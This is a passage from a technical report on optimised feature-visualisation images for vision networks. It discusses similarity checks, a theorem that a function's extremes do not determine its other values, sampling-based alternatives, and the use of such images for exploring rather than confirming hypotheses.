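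The paper used Pearson correlation, averaged over the layers. Ordinary optimised images again scored poorly. The new images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other.

A score can exceed 1, although Geirhos and colleagues treat 1 as the upper limit. For example, if the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and an equally strong, unrelated pattern of its own, two photographs have a correlation of 0.5. An image with the shared pattern at double strength and its own unrelated pattern at normal strength has a correlation of 0.63 with each photograph.

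The good result is also partly due to the method's design, because it starts from a photograph and penalises moving away from that photograph's activations. A method that returned another photograph of the class unchanged would score about 1 without explaining anything. The search still contributes to the result, because similarity to other photographs of the class was highest at a moderate λ rather than the strongest one.

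However, the method mainly explains the response to one photograph, not the class. In one example, the network had labelled a barber's shop as a truck, and the shop turned out to have a wrinkled curtain that resembled the side of a truck. The optimised pictures can mislead when the photograph contains no evidence for the chosen class. For example, optimising a photograph of an iguana to raise the "school bus" logit adds bus-like features, even though the original photograph strongly lowers that logit. The paper therefore hides regions to which an attribution method assigns little importance, with importance measured on a scale set by many photographs.

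In a test with people, accuracy was 58 percent with these images, 56 percent with the photographs that most activate a feature, and 50 percent with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but the standard errors were about 5 points, so the 2.5-point gap between the two kinds of explanation is weak evidence that these images help more than photographs.

Görgün and colleagues did not run the check on VITAL, their method of matching the activations of real photographs, but they did map the activations in the last hidden layer in two dimensions for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five clusters. The Fourier-form images all fell in one spot away from these clusters, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right ones. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, although Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog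 in them. An image can therefore produce activations similar to those of photographs and still be unclear to people. As with FID, the comparison favours VITAL and DeepInversion because they match hidden activations.

### Two functions with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues' theorem is about what anyone could infer from a perfect search. Let f be a function whose input entries and output all lie between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. Suppose we know the inputs at which f is highest and lowest, and its values there, and want to predict f at some other input.

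If we always guess halfway between the highest and lowest values, our error is never more than half the range. According to the theorem, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any method and any network, there is another network with the same highest and lowest values for which the method's largest error is at least half the range.

The functions x¹⁰ and x^0.1 illustrate the problem. On the interval from 0 to 1, both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, however, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. We therefore can't predict from the minimum and maximum alone which of them the value at x = 0.5 is closer to.

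Networks with only one hidden unit can behave in the same way. As x goes from 0 to 1, ReLU(2x − 1) stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. The two outputs match at x = 0 and x = 1 but differ by the full range at x = 0.5.

### Assumptions that make prediction possible

Knowing more about the function can help, but less than one might expect. The table summarises the results for ten kinds of function. The middle column covers both exact and approximate prediction, since the results are the same for both.

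| What we know about the function | Can we predict its values? | Can we predict whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its rate of change never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
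| It is monotone (only rises or only falls) | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. This excludes x^0.1, but the largest error can still be at least a quarter of the range.

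A limit L on the rate of change helps if it is tight. Suppose again that f is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With L = 1, f must be a straight line between these points. With L = 1.2, its value at x = 0.5 must be between 0.4 and 0.6, but with L = 2, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Adversarial training helps by making a network less sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't provide a known limit that holds over the large distance between an optimised image and a photograph.

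The negative answer for linear functions with several inputs may seem surprising. Take these two:

- 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1
- 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. When each entry of the input has its own upper and lower limit, the search ends at a corner of the allowed region. The corner shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

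The linear classifier from the start of this report had a limit on the length of the input instead. Its optimised input was (6, −8), with a score of 50. Multiplying this input by 50 and dividing by its squared length, 100, gives the weights (3, −4), from which we can predict every other score. Geirhos and colleagues note this exception and add that a penalty during the search could have the same effect. A length limit or an L2 penalty therefore makes it possible to predict the other scores of a linear function, but not those of a deep network, because its gradient at the optimised input can differ from its gradient at a photograph.

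### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem shows that a misleading function always exists, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their counterexamples are very simple, so there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them. How often training produces such functions is an open problem.

The theorem is less relevant to ordinary classifiers than the table suggests, for two reasons. In the row about fitting the training data, the theorem allows any data, so the misleading network might fit data quite unlike ImageNet. The theorem also measures the largest error over all possible inputs, most of which look like static. Two networks could give very different outputs on static and still agree on every photograph.

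In another respect, the theorem favours optimised images too much, because it assumes that the search finds the true maximum. Görgün and colleagues tested 90 hidden units of a ResNet-50 and found that the Fourier-form images activated them less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. For many of those units, the search evidently ended well below the maximum.

People in the earlier experiments also predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the theorem, because a person's way of reading the images can work for one unit and fail for another with the same extremes, and nobody knows in advance which units it will work for. This is true of any single unit, but testing people on a sample of units does show how often they succeed. Their accuracy was near chance on less extreme photographs, as one would expect if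 an optimised image mostly shows how a unit responds near its maximum.

The theory also suggests that units with simpler behaviour should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which they already had results from people. They started searches from photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). Measuring later steps added little, and a second measure, how far the whole search path departed from a straight line, was unrelated to people's success. The researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

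The theorem still applies if photographs replace the optimised images. The photographs that activate a unit most will pass the similarity check, since they are photographs. But two functions can agree on their five or ten highest-scoring photographs and still differ elsewhere.

### Sampling instead of maximising

One response is to stop looking for a single best image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the highest point of an objective can be very unrepresentative in high dimensions, even if the objective includes a prior. For example, if an input has 150,528 independent entries, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the single most probable input is all zeros, but nearly every random sample has a length of about 388.

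They propose to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of a natural image, s(x) is the activation of interest and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image, with activations of 0, 1 and 2, which make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of natural images. With β = 1, their shares become 74, 20 and 6 percent, and with β = 3, they become 13, 27 and 60 percent. Maximising the activation would show only the third kind, while samples at several values of β would also show images that produce moderate activations.

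Zhou and colleagues approximate p(x) with a diffusion model and steer it with the gradient of s(x). They tested this on 100 hidden features of DINOv3, a recent vision network trained without labels. Four people and two language models rated how clearly each set of images showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for their method and 1.92 for MACO.

Zhou and colleagues did not run the similarity check, so although the ratings show that the images are clearer, they do not show that the network processes them like photographs. They also acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses. Other image generators have the same problem.

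### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues still advise using optimised images to explore a network, but not to confirm a conclusion about it. They recommend combining the images with other methods, including real examples, and ask anyone who proposes a new method to run the similarity check on it.

They are more sceptical about using optimised images to audit a network that someone else has trained. In one demonstration, they altered Inception-V1 so that the optimised images for its classes showed things unrelated to those classes, while its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

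Optimised images can suggest an idea that researchers then test on photographs, as happened with the captioning network that described birds on empty branches. The optimised images had branches but no birds, which suggested that the network didn't need a bird to produce that caption. The researchers then removed the bird from a real photograph and got the same caption. That test would have been just as convincing if the idea had come from somewhere else, so it didn't matter whether the network processed the optimised images like photographs.

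The same applies to the dumbbell. If the optimised image contains an arm, that is a reason to test the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms. The absence of an arm doesn't make the test unnecessary, because the search or the prior may have excluded it.
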